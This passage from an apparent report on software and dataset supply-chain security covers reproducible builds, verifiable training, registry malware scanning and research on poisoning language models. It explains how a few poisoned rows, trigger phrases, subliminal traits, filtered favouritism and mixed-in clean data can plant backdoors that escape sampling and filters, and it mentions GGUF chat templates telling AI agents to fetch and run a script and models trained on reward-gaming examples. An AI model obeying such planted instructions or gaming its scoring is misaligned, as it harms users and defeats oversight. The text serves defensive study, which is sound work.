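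They tested Lily on 13 programs with real or planted backdoors. One was vsFTPd, a file server that once gave full control of the machine to anyone whose username contained ":)". In ten-minute runs, Lily caught the backdoor 90% of the time in single commits and 83% in whole releases. It raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs on harmless commits and 4.3% of runs on harmless releases. The 13 programs did not include xz, and Kokkonis and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can use cryptographic checks like those in xz to keep test inputs from setting off a backdoor. The results are encouraging, but they don't show that Lily would have caught Jia Tan's backdoor.

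### From raw sources to a dataset

Making a dataset is also a kind of build, and other people can repeat many of its steps exactly. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox et al., 2026) describes how the company Gensyn assembled the training data for a small language model from four public collections. Gensyn applied only three filters of its own. It kept pages from one collection of educational web text if they had scored at least 3 for quality, kept code files if they were permissively licensed and no larger than a megabyte, and dropped empty documents. Anyone with the same four collections can apply these rules and should get the same documents.

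Even shuffling is repeatable, because software usually calculates its random numbers from a starting number, called a seed. Gensyn published its seed, 42, and designed the shuffling so that the documents come out in the same order on any machine.

The raw sources have to stay the same too. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a website or data supplier can change its content or format without telling users. Anyone who wants others to be able to rebuild a dataset therefore has to save a copy of the raw material, which copyright or privacy rules may forbid them to share.

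Work done by people is much harder to repeat. The labels in a preference dataset depend on who judged the answers, what instructions they had and how the organisers settled disagreements. A second group of judges would disagree with the first on some pairs, even if everyone was honest. The people who wrote the answers in Dolly couldn't produce them again word for word either.

Whether answers written by a model can be regenerated exactly depends on the model and how it is run. Even if the software always picks the most probable next word and uses a fixed seed, the output can differ between types of graphics chip, a problem that *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) addresses. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), a model's response can also depend on which other requests the server is processing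 in the same batch. Engineers can remove that dependence, but in a comparison by Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (*CertiSum*, 2026), one method for doing so made the model take 1.6 to 2.1 times as long. Regenerating the answers is therefore becoming realistic for an open model whose exact weights are still available. If the answers came from a commercial model that its provider has since changed or withdrawn, nobody outside the company can regenerate them.

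It makes sense to save human labels and sampled answers and treat them as part of the source. A handwritten answer, like the handmade test files in xz, can't be rebuilt from anything earlier. But anyone doing a rebuild must then take those rows on trust, so an attacker who knew which parts of a dataset others could regenerate would put the poison in the rest.

Many builds that could be repeated in principle also lack the records needed to do so. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) checked 198 of the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories of language models compressed to run on ordinary computers. None recorded everything needed to repeat the compression exactly. But when Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings for four of the repositories, seven of the eight files they tried to reproduce were identical to the originals. There seems to be no similar count for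 datasets, but most of the missing information would be just as easy to record: the version of each script, its settings and the hash of each input.

### Fifty extra rows

Suppose the gardening dataset's author publishes a snapshot of 140,000 questions and answers from a gardening forum, along with the snapshot's hash and a script. The script drops 31,000 answers shorter than twenty words and then 9,000 exact duplicates. A stranger checks the hash, runs the script and gets 100,000 rows, but the dataset on the hub has 100,050.

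The stranger hashes every row in both files and compares the two lists. All 100,000 rebuilt rows are in the published file, along with 50 that the script can't have produced, and all 50 mention marmalade. The stranger can find these rows without knowing what they might do to a model. The comparison works whether a thief added the rows with a stolen token or the author added them before signing the file, and signatures don't catch the second case. Comparing only the totals could miss an attack, because an attacker could have replaced 50 rows and left the total at 100,000.

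The mismatch doesn't prove bad intent, because the author might have written 50 extra examples by hand and forgotten to say so, or changed the script after publishing it. But the stranger now has 50 rows to ask about instead of 100,050.

Now suppose the attacker posted the same 50 questions and answers on the forum a month before the author took the snapshot. The snapshot then has 140,050 entries. The poisoned answers are long enough and none is a duplicate, so all 50 pass both filters. The author and the stranger both follow the published recipe and get the same 100,050 rows, including the 50 poisoned ones, so the hashes match.

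Liu and Tsai describe the same limit for compressed models. If someone honestly compresses a malicious model, anyone who repeats the compression will get the same malicious file. A dishonest author could also poison the gardening dataset through the recipe, for example with a filter that drops every ordinary answer about marmalade and keeps the attacker's. A rebuild would still match, although anyone who read the recipe could question the filter.

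### From a dataset to a model

Retraining a model on the same rows usually gives slightly different weights, mainly because rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits can get two answers when it adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from the left, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the other 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

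Real computers keep more digits, but training requires an enormous number of sums. Graphics chips split each sum into parts and add the parts in an order that can depend on the number of chips, who made them, and sometimes which part finishes first. Each small difference in the results changes the weights slightly, and the next step starts from the changed weights. Two runs with identical settings can produce meaningfully different models, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*.

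Early attempts to verify training therefore required only an approximate match. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed that a developer give an inspector the training data, the code, and copies of the model's weights saved at regular intervals. The inspector picks some intervals, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and measures how far the resulting weights are from the developer's. The error is this distance divided by the average distance the weights moved during the interval in the original and repeated training. If the weights moved 10 units each time and the results are 0.2 apart, the error is 2%, which the inspector might accept as ordinary hardware noise.

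Retraining takes a lot of computation, so the inspector also runs a test that needs less of it on all the intervals. A model is usually better at predicting text it has just trained on than text it hasn't seen. If the developer claims that the model trained on certain rows between two saved copies, its predictions should improve more on those rows than on other text from the first copy to the second. The developer also has to set the initial weights and the order of the data by an agreed method, which makes it harder to invent a false training history that leads to the same model.

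These checks could require as little as 1.3% of the computation used in the original training run. They were meant to catch large lies, such as a developer hiding a whole category of data. Choi and colleagues say that an inspector who does so little computation is almost certain to miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few examples. Fifty poisoned rows in 100,050 are about 0.05% of the data, so this method offers little protection against poisoning.

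*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) tried to control the hardware differences themselves. Training that gives identical results on every run has since become increasingly standard in industry, according to *DASH* (January 2026), even though it can slow the work by up to 37.9%. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made the whole training process for its V4 model repeatable in this sense.

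Repeating a training run on one's own machines helps with finding bugs, but an outside inspector may have different machines. PyTorch, which many developers use for training, guarantees repeatable results only within one release on one platform. Donaghy and colleagues solved this problem for OPEN-1B by making every kind of machine add numbers in the same order, round in the same way and draw the same random numbers. Anyone can repeat individual training steps of this 1.6-billion-parameter model, bit for bit, on an ordinary PC or a recent Apple computer.

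Cesarano and Monperrus had treated these mismatches as inherent to training, but OPEN-1B, published in September 2026, shows that they can be avoided if training runs more slowly. On its cluster of 48 chips, the reproducible software was about five times slower than ordinary, well-optimised software. Partly for this reason, Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable model, and OPEN-1B did worse on most tests.

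Checking the model also takes many people. Its training took 80,957 steps, far too many for one ordinary computer to check, so Donaghy and colleagues want independent volunteers to check different steps until they have covered the whole run. The volunteers all depend on Gensyn's proprietary mathematical software. Drexel and colleagues warn that if everyone who rebuilds a program uses the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same corrupted program. A shared training library carries a similar risk.

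The extra computing time is already coming down. CertiSum, published in November 2026, takes advantage of the very short numbers that some developers now use to save computing power. A computer can usually add such numbers without rounding, and then the order of addition doesn't matter. In one test this was true of 99.2% of the results. The software checks for it as it runs and uses slower, exact methods where it has to. Rhyner and colleagues trained a model of 8 billion parameters on chips from both AMD and NVIDIA and got identical weights, but they compared only 200 steps, so nobody has yet shown this for a full training run. In their main speed tests, each step took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than with the ordinary method.

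These methods could catch a developer who secretly trains on extra rows, or an attacker who breaks into the training cluster and adds some. A single undeclared row would normally change the weights, so anyone who repeated that training step would get a different hash. The approximate checks of 2023 would almost certainly have missed a change that small.

But if the marmalade rows are in the declared dataset, everyone who repeats the training will get the same backdoored model and a matching hash. Donaghy and colleagues say their audit "does not eliminate biases" but lets people know exactly which data could have caused them. They relied largely on the creators of the four public collections to filter out bad material. Someone could therefore verify all 80,957 steps of OPEN-1B without learning whether any documents had been poisoned.

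## Automatic scanning of packages and datasets

Scanners are programs that check each upload for signs of an attack. They are meant to show whether the declared material is harmful, which a rebuild can't do. A registry can scan far more files than people could read.

### What package scanners check

Names are the easiest thing to check because the program needs only the new name and a list of popular ones. PyPI now automatically flags possible typosquatting when somebody creates a project, so it should flag a name like "reqzests" before anyone installs the package. But a similar name is weak evidence of an attack. An honest package of train times called "timetable" would differ from "tidetable" by only one letter.

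Most scanners also examine the code, usually without running it. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, built a detector that reduces each Python package to several hundred measurements, from which a machine learning model judges whether the package is malicious. The measurements cover these signs, among others:

- The package runs its own code during installation.
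- The code uses any of 215 sensitive functions, such as those that open network connections, read files or run system commands.
- Those functions appear in a suspicious order. Code that collects details about the machine and then contacts the network, for example, fits the pattern for stealing information.
- The author has obfuscated the code, which means disguising it. A web address might appear as a string of meaningless letters that the program decodes only when it runs.

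Legitimate packages do most of these things too. Tidetable might contact a server to fetch tomorrow's tides and would need to read files to load past ones. A network connection during installation is harder to explain, so a good scanner has to account for where and when the code does something as well as what it does.

### Why most alarms can be false

PyPI gains about 700 to 800 new projects a day. Suppose that 750 arrive today and 1% of them are malicious. A scanner catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. These percentages are only illustrative, but they lead to a surprising result:

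- There are 7.5 malicious packages on average, and the scanner catches 90% of them, which makes about 7 true alerts.
- There are 742.5 honest packages, and the scanner flags 2% of them, which makes about 15 false alerts.

About two-thirds of the scanner's alerts are false, even though it correctly clears 98% of harmless packages. This is called the base-rate problem. Harmless packages outnumber malicious ones by 99 to 1, so the 2% it wrongly flags produce more alerts than all the malicious ones do.

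The real proportions are less favourable. Montaruli and colleagues collected new releases from PyPI, including new versions of existing packages, for 37 days in spring 2025. About six of the roughly 2,500 releases a day were malicious. The same imaginary scanner would have raised about five true alerts and 50 false ones a day.

In *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022) asked how many false alarms PyPI's administrators could tolerate. They published the study the next year as *Bad Snakes*, its better-known title. PyPI had introduced its own malware checks in February 2020, but its administrators stopped using them two years later.

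Vu and colleagues interviewed two people from PyPI's maintainer community and one academic. They learned that an administrator would spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports. PyPI was already removing about 20 malicious packages a week, which at a minute each took up all of that time. The administrators considered even a 0.01% false-alarm rate too high. With 20,000 releases a week, that rate would have meant two false alarms a week.

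The researchers then tested PyPI's checks and two other free tools on 168 malicious packages, 1,430 popular ones and 986 chosen at random. When the tools scanned all the Python files, these shares of packages set off at least one alarm:

| Tool | Malicious packages | Popular packages | Random packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI's own checks | 85.7% | 94.2% | 67.8% |
| OSS Detect Backdoor | 85.1% | 96.6% | 77.2% |
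| Bandit4Mal | 90.5% | 96.6% | 84.6% |

All three tools flagged popular packages more often than malware. Popular packages contain much more code, which gives a scanner more chances to find something odd, and one of them set off 124,267 alerts. Scanning only the installation script reduced false alarms from PyPI's checks to 14.9% of the random packages, but missed about 41% of the malware. Ignoring packages with only a few alerts didn't help either, because no malicious installation script set off more than three of PyPI's alerts, and a higher threshold would have missed them all.

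Those figures are now out of date. At one setting, Montaruli and colleagues' detector caught 180 of the 216 malicious releases in their 37-day collection and raised 781 false alarms. At a stricter setting, it caught 92 and raised 81 false alarms. They argue that the stricter setting fits the 20-minute budget, since checking the false alarms would take about 15 minutes a week. But checking the true alerts as well brings the total to about 33 minutes a week, which is still manageable, particularly as PyPI now has a dedicated security engineer.

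Attackers can also adapt to avoid detection. In a laboratory test, disguising malicious packages without changing what they did cut the detection rate of the researchers' best model from 95% to 24%. Training it on disguised examples raised the rate to 87%. Real attackers have also started to hide code outside the installation script. Only 35 of the 92 malicious releases caught at the stricter setting had the harmful code there.

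The study may also have undercounted what scanners miss, because the 216 malicious releases were only those that somebody, or the detector itself, had found. If one of the other releases had contained a backdoor as well hidden as the one in xz, the study would have counted that release as benign. Vu's interviewees didn't expect any automatic check to stop a sophisticated attacker. They wanted help with the steady stream of crude attacks, like the PyPI wave of March 2024, and modern scanners seem suited to that.

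### Reports and quarantine

Vu and colleagues found that an informal system was working while PyPI's own checks were failing. Security companies and independent researchers scanned PyPI with their own tools, sorted through the false alarms themselves and reported the real malware. This earned them publicity and gave the administrators a short list of packages that somebody had already examined.

PyPI has since built this arrangement into the registry. Any logged-in user can report a project through its web page, and trusted researchers can send reports directly from their own software. A few people send many of the reports. According to PyPI's 2024 review, *Safety & Security Engineer*, 76 people had reported malware by then, and three of them had each sent more than 200 reports.

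In 2025 PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports, 66% of them within 4 hours and 92% within 24 hours. The slowest took 4 days. This is impressive for a registry that had relied on a few volunteers, but these times exclude any time the malware spent on PyPI before somebody reported it.

Administrators can now quarantine a suspicious project, which temporarily stops people from easily installing it while someone investigates. If the report was mistaken, they can restore the project intact. Previously, they had to either leave the project alone or remove it and destroy its history. False alarms now do much less harm, so the registry can act on weaker evidence.

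Some quarantines no longer need an administrator. Reports from trusted researchers carry extra weight, and enough of them trigger a quarantine automatically. Automatic quarantine helps most when nobody is on duty. In 2024 PyPI had no round-the-clock team, and one report waited about 100 hours over a holiday weekend.

### Two and a half hours of LiteLLM

An attack in early 2026 showed how much damage can happen even when the response is fast. After the security scanner Trivy was compromised, attackers obtained a token that let them publish LiteLLM, a Python package that programmers use to connect their software to language models from different companies. They released versions that stole passwords and other secrets during installation.

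According to PyPI's *Incident Report*, the first report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour and 12 minutes later. In those two and a half hours, people and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI handled two-thirds of its reports in 2025 within four hours, and it handled this one well within that time.

Neither a name check nor a scanner that examined only new projects could have helped, because the package was the real LiteLLM, an existing project. The download count is more meaningful here than for crossenv, whose small total came mostly from servers that copy the whole registry. LiteLLM is normally installed 15 to 20 million times a week. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations during the attack fetched whatever version was newest. The rest presumably specified an older version and were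 safe.

The same chain of attacks reached another package, telnyx, where trusted reports triggered an automatic quarantine. The quarantine still took 1 hour and 57 minutes from the first report, longer than the response for LiteLLM. An automatic system can act only once it has enough evidence, which may take longer to gather for a package with fewer users.

### Waiting before installing

Users can avoid many of these attacks by waiting before they install new releases. PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes an installation program ignore any release younger than, say, three days. If the gardening author's computer had used this setting, it would have installed the previous version of LiteLLM, and PyPI would have quarantined the malicious versions long before they became eligible for installation.

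A three-day wait would also have protected people from telnyx and from nearly all of the March 2024 wave. It would not have stopped crossenv, which was available for 13 days, or the xz and event-stream attacks, which went unnoticed for weeks. Waiting helps only because it gives other people time to find a problem.

Waiting also delays security fixes. An attacker who learns about a flaw from the announcement of its fix can use it against everyone who is still waiting to update. Dependabot and Renovate, two popular tools that update dependencies automatically, therefore skip the wait for security updates by default. This exception is sensible, but it works only if someone has correctly identified the release as a security update.

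If everybody waited three days before installing a new release, fewer people would notice problems early. Thirteen of the reports about LiteLLM came from concerned users, some of whom had probably installed it. Researchers would still scan new uploads, since they don't need anyone to install a package first. Waiting therefore works best alongside the scanning and reporting that PyPI already has.

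### What Hugging Face scans

Dataset hubs already do some of the same scanning. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub runs every file in a repository through ClamAV, a free antivirus program, each time somebody commits a change. If ClamAV finds a problem, the hub warns users and advises the owner to remove the file. Cisco supplies the hub with an updated version of ClamAV and has announced that it will scan every public file there, including those unrelated to models.

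A different scan covers pickle files, which store Python objects. Many people use them to share model weights, but a pickle file can also run code when opened. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the hub lists the outside functions each file calls on and highlights any that look suspicious. It warns that the method is "not 100% foolproof" and that users remain responsible for checking what they download.

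A scanner from the company Trail of Bits is stricter. It flags any function in a model file that isn't on its list of permitted functions. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) points out that nobody could list every dangerous function in every Python library. A list of permitted functions is much shorter, because a file of model weights needs to do little except load numbers. In tests, the scanner caught all the malicious files and passed 99% of the safe ones.

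Hugging Face also checks each upload for passwords and access tokens included by mistake. If a token still works, the hub emails the author, according to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*. This might prevent some thefts that use leaked tokens like those Lanyado found. Outside companies provide further scans. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that JFrog's program reduces false alarms by checking whether code inside model files is actually malicious. Since October 2025 the hub has also displayed results for both models and datasets from VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many security tools.

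These scans are useful for datasets because attackers use datasets to deliver code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 intrusion into the company's own systems that began with a malicious dataset, although the company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models or datasets.

None of the scans in Hugging Face's list examines what a model would learn from a dataset's rows. VirusTotal (2025) mentions data poisoning as a growing risk, but the tools it describes analyse files and code. Suppose the gardening dataset is a plain Parquet table that contains the marmalade rows. ClamAV finds no known malware, the pickle scan has nothing to examine, and the search for passwords finds none, so the file gets an "ok" badge. Every scan has worked correctly, but a user could easily think the badge means somebody checked the answers.

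The hub can run programs that read a dataset's rows. In July 2024 it began an experiment with Presidio, a tool that estimates how much personal information a dataset contains. Hugging Face's *Experimenting with Automatic PII Detection on the Hub using Presidio* (2024) shows a report on one dataset in which the tool had found a few email addresses and some sensitive details. An email address has a recognisable form wherever it appears, but poisoned content may not. If an attacker added "Ahoy" to the end of an answer about marmalade, a filter would have to recognise the word as poisoned without knowing that the attacker had chosen it.

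The list also lacks a check for look-alike names. In May 2026 someone published a repository called "Open-OSS/privacy-filter", which imitated an OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. It contained a program that stole information from Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. The Hacker News (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, which took the repository to the top of the hub's trending list, and mentions a suspicion that someone had inflated the numbers to make it look trustworthy.

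A name check would be harder to run on a hub than on PyPI. Each PyPI project needs a unique name, but a Hugging Face dataset's name only has to be unique within one account, and people often publish honest copies and adaptations under similar names. A check that flagged every dataset with a name like "alpaca-cleaned" would mostly catch legitimate work. The hub could instead look for the combination that gave this repository away, a new account with a famous name and a copied description.

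### Five repositories in 3.27 million

Scanning for code can work well on a whole hub, as a recent search shows. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). The search focused on GGUF files, a format for models that people run on their own computers. These files include a chat template, a short program that arranges the conversation into the form the model expects. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the scan examined 572,184 of these templates without running any.

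It found five malicious repositories from two accounts. Two contained a hidden program for taking control of Windows computers, and three contained instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. The five had 2,428 downloads in total. The title calls these "victims", but Düzgün explains that the count measures downloads, so the number of people could be lower. Many of those people may also have been unharmed, because just loading one of the files did nothing.

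A scanner that wrongly flagged only 0.01% of the 3.27 million repositories would have produced about 327 false alerts along with the five true ones. Düzgün's scanner could be more precise because a GGUF file has a fixed layout and a template has a limited purpose, so a program can check for things that don't belong there. But such specific checks may have missed attacks that used other methods, so five is a minimum count of the malicious repositories.

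ThreatRoundup reports that the hub's antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert about these files. One attacker uploaded two of the models with harmless templates, then replaced the templates about four days later. Anyone who had examined only the original templates would have found nothing wrong, which is a good reason to scan every new version, as Hugging Face does, and to restart any waiting period after each change.

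Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). A copy of one was still available from another service, Ollama, with the same hash as the malicious file. Once researchers have identified a bad file, even a simple scanner can find identical copies by comparing hashes.

The search covered models, and there seems to be no comparable public scan of every dataset on the hub. Datasets could also be scanned for malicious code, which would probably be easier in some ways because a plain table has no chat template. But even a perfect scan would not detect poisoned rows, because it would check for material that doesn't belong in the file, and poisoned rows in an instruction dataset are questions and answers, which do belong there.

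### Would waiting protect a dataset?

Users of a dataset lose little by waiting to adopt a new version, since last week's will usually do. Whether waiting helps depends on what has gone wrong and who might notice it.

Suppose a thief uses a stolen token to add forty marmalade rows to a dataset on a Friday evening. On Monday the author sees a change in the history that she didn't make, and she restores the old version. Anyone who waits three days before using a new version avoids the new rows. Hugging Face could help authors catch such changes in time by emailing them about every change and letting them freeze a dataset immediately, before anyone has worked out what the new rows do. Waiting would also help if the thief had added a malicious program, since scanners and outside researchers might find it in the meantime.

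Now suppose the marmalade rows were in the dataset from the start, because the author planted them or unknowingly copied them from another dataset. She has no unexpected change to notice. Anyone who downloads the dataset sees no sign of a problem, and most dataset repositories in the 2023 count had no discussions where someone might have raised one.

The earliest users might eventually notice something odd in their models, but only after they have trained them and somebody has asked the models about marmalade. Three days is far too short for this to happen, and if everyone waited longer before using the data, nobody would train the models that might reveal the problem. For rows like these, a month's delay protects users no better than three days unless somebody who can recognise the poison spends the month examining the data.

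## Why poisoned examples are harder to inspect than code

Someone who suspects a software package can run it on a spare computer and watch what it does, but they can't check a dataset this way because it isn't a program.

### Running a program and training on a row

Suppose tidetable contains a few lines that steal passwords. A specialist can install it in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it can't do damage, and record every request it makes to the operating system. To steal passwords, the package has to open the file that holds them and contact a server, and both requests appear in the record. The specialist can then trace them to the lines responsible. An attacker could try to write a backdoor that makes only the requests the program makes anyway. Kokkonis and colleagues, whose Lily tool relies on such records, can't rule this out in theory but think it would be hard.

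The nearest equivalent for a dataset is to fine-tune a model on it and ask the model questions. This takes more computing power than running a program, and it reveals the problem only if the tester happens to mention marmalade. Even if the model passes, the dataset may not be safe, because a different model might have learned the behavior, or the same model might have learned it if other data had been mixed in.

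Programs can also hide what they do. A sandbox would probably have recorded very little of the event-stream or xz attack, because both payloads stayed dormant outside their targets. But investigators could eventually read the code and find the condition that activated each payload. A poisoned model has no such code to read, because the attacker embeds the hidden behaviour in the weights, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains.

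### How few rows are enough

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of poisoned instruction data in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned models to judge short texts, for example whether a film review was positive or a comment abusive. The training data came from ten datasets with about 500 examples each, and the researchers put up to 400 poisoned examples into five of them. These were meant to make the model give a favourable judgement of any text containing the trigger phrase "James Bond".

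After training on data that included 100 wrongly labelled examples, a model with 3 billion parameters misjudged 92.8% of negative texts about James Bond, on 13 tasks it hadn't trained on. A careful reader could have caught those examples, since a scathing review marked "positive" looks wrong. The researchers therefore also tried examples with correct labels. The misjudgement rate was 55.6% with 100 of these and 77.6% with 400. Accuracy on ordinary texts didn't suffer. The models are old now, and 100 examples were about 2% of the data, which is a large share for an attacker to control.

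In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the success of an attack on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs a certain share, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the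 text.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger came after the request. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Gibberish is easy to teach, and more complicated behaviour may need more examples. The researchers also didn't test whether the pretraining backdoor would survive the safety training that normally follows. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. So 250 documents may not be enough to corrupt a finished commercial model, but the result means we can no longer assume that a big enough dataset will dilute poisoned examples until they have no effect.

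### Reading a sample

Suppose an attacker has put 100 marmalade rows into a gardening dataset of 100,000, and a volunteer reads 1,000 rows chosen at random. Each poisoned row has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 100 are left out is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the volunteer has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one.

If 250 rows in a million are poisoned, a volunteer who reads a random sample of 1,000 has about a 22% chance of seeing any of them.

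The volunteer also has to recognise the poison. If someone who has come across it has a one-in-ten chance of realising what it is, the overall chance of detection drops to about 6% in the smaller dataset and 2% in the larger. One in ten is a guess, but a single "Ahoy" at the end of a sensible answer does look like a joke. A second "Ahoy", also in an answer about marmalade, would look more like a pattern. The volunteer has a 26% chance of seeing two or more poisoned examples in the smaller dataset and less than a 3% chance in the larger.

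Reading more rows is tedious but possible. A reviewer who read about 3,000 rows would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 100 poisoned ones, and reading about 12,000 would give the same chance for the 250 in a million. At a minute per row, that would take 50 and 200 hours, which is feasible for a company. An AI model can read every row, which removes the need to sample. But if the poisoned rows look like all the others, more effort doesn't make them easier to recognize.

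### Rows with no visible sign of the trait

In *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a fondness for owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on only those numbers. The lists never mentioned owls, but the student became fond of owls too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the effect was reliable in the original experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also appeared with Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese open model.

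The effect seems to need a teacher and a student that started out as the same model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that it almost vanished when Cloud and colleagues trained Qwen on data from GPT-4o. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem that helps to explain this. If the student trains on anything the teacher wrote, one small enough step moves its weights towards the teacher's. Roughly, if the teacher differs from the student only in a fondness for owls, their weights differ slightly, and training the student to imitate the teacher at any task makes that difference smaller.

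The same file of numbers can poison one model and be harmless to another, so a reader can't tell from the file alone whether it will harm a given model.

Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, also saw a version of it with full fine-tuning, though in most of those runs it faded as training went on. Egan and colleagues cite two studies in which the trait disappeared when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing.

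Ordinary language can carry a model's traits just as number lists can, and it stands out less in an instruction dataset. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested this with faithful paraphrases. Training on them raised a student model's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. The paper suggests that recording which model wrote the data, and testing that model directly, may still work where filtering the text doesn't. Provenance records, which are already used to protect software, could be more useful here than reading the rows.

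Draganov and colleagues showed that a hidden attitude can pass even between unrelated models. They had Google's Gemma-3 write short answers to the 52,000 requests in Alpaca while favouring a target such as the United Kingdom, then removed every answer in which a keyword search or an AI judge detected the favouritism. One remaining example converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit. After training on such examples, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 often named the United Kingdom when asked questions such as which country was its favourite. The attack worked for nearly all the combinations of teacher model, student model and target in the main tests.

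In those tests, however, every row in the dataset was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean rows, the poisoned share of the data mattered more than the number of poisoned rows, contrary to what Souly and colleagues found for their simpler backdoors. Two thousand poisoned rows out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. This kind of poison therefore suits an attacker who publishes a whole "cleaned" dataset better than one who slips forty rows into somebody else's.

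### Clean rows that strengthen a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues found that adding harmless data can make poison stronger. In their main experiment, a teacher model instructed to speak German wrote 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and Qwen3-8B never answered in German when fine-tuned on them alone. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and never did so for anyone else.

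Longer training doesn't explain this. Another student trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the large mixture had needed still gave no German answers. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time. With the total held at 30,000 lists, the backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned and absent when none or all were.

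The proposed explanation is that the number task and the name Michael always appear together in the poisoned lists, so the student can link the German influence to the task instead of the name. Ordinary conversations don't involve number lists, so no German appears there. The clean lists have the same task without the German influence, which leaves only the name to link it to.

They also express this as a formula. The strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

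L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

where P is the number of poisoned rows, N is the number of clean rows, and q measures how closely the clean rows resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c reflect how strongly training resists connecting the trait with the task and with the name. The researchers set them to 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned rows and no clean ones, L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. With 100,000 closely matching clean rows, L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%. The experiment gave 0% and 72%. Since the constants are illustrative, the closeness of the match isn't strong evidence, but the formula gets the shape right. It doesn't explain why Gemma-3-4b, a smaller Google model, learned the backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data at all.

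The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning, in a small program that recognises handwritten digits. Its poisoned examples were digits with a white patch in the corner, wrongly labelled "7". Adding 9,000 clean digits to the training data raised the share of other patched digits that the program called a 7 from 9.8% to 60.5%.

A more worrying test used examples of a model gaming the scoring of its tasks, under an instruction to care only about passing. Under that instruction, a model trained on the poisoned data alone gave broadly harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 6.7% of the time. The rate rose to 15.7% when clean examples were mixed in, compared with 4.3% for a model without this training.

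The language experiments used two small models, nearly always with LoRA, and general instruction data had no effect in some of them. Still, they show that a team could test a new dataset by fine-tuning a model on it alone, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by adding the dataset to its usual training mix. The two xz test files were also harmless without the script that unpacked them, but that script was malicious and someone could have found it, whereas the poisoned dataset needs only honest data to produce the backdoor.

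### Preferences without a false word

An attacker can poison a preference dataset without writing any text, by changing which answer is marked as better. Suppose one answer recommends lettuce for a shady bed, the other recommends spinach, and both are good advice. If the attacker moves the mark from lettuce to spinach, the only thing a reader can object to is a judgement that honest people would disagree about anyway.

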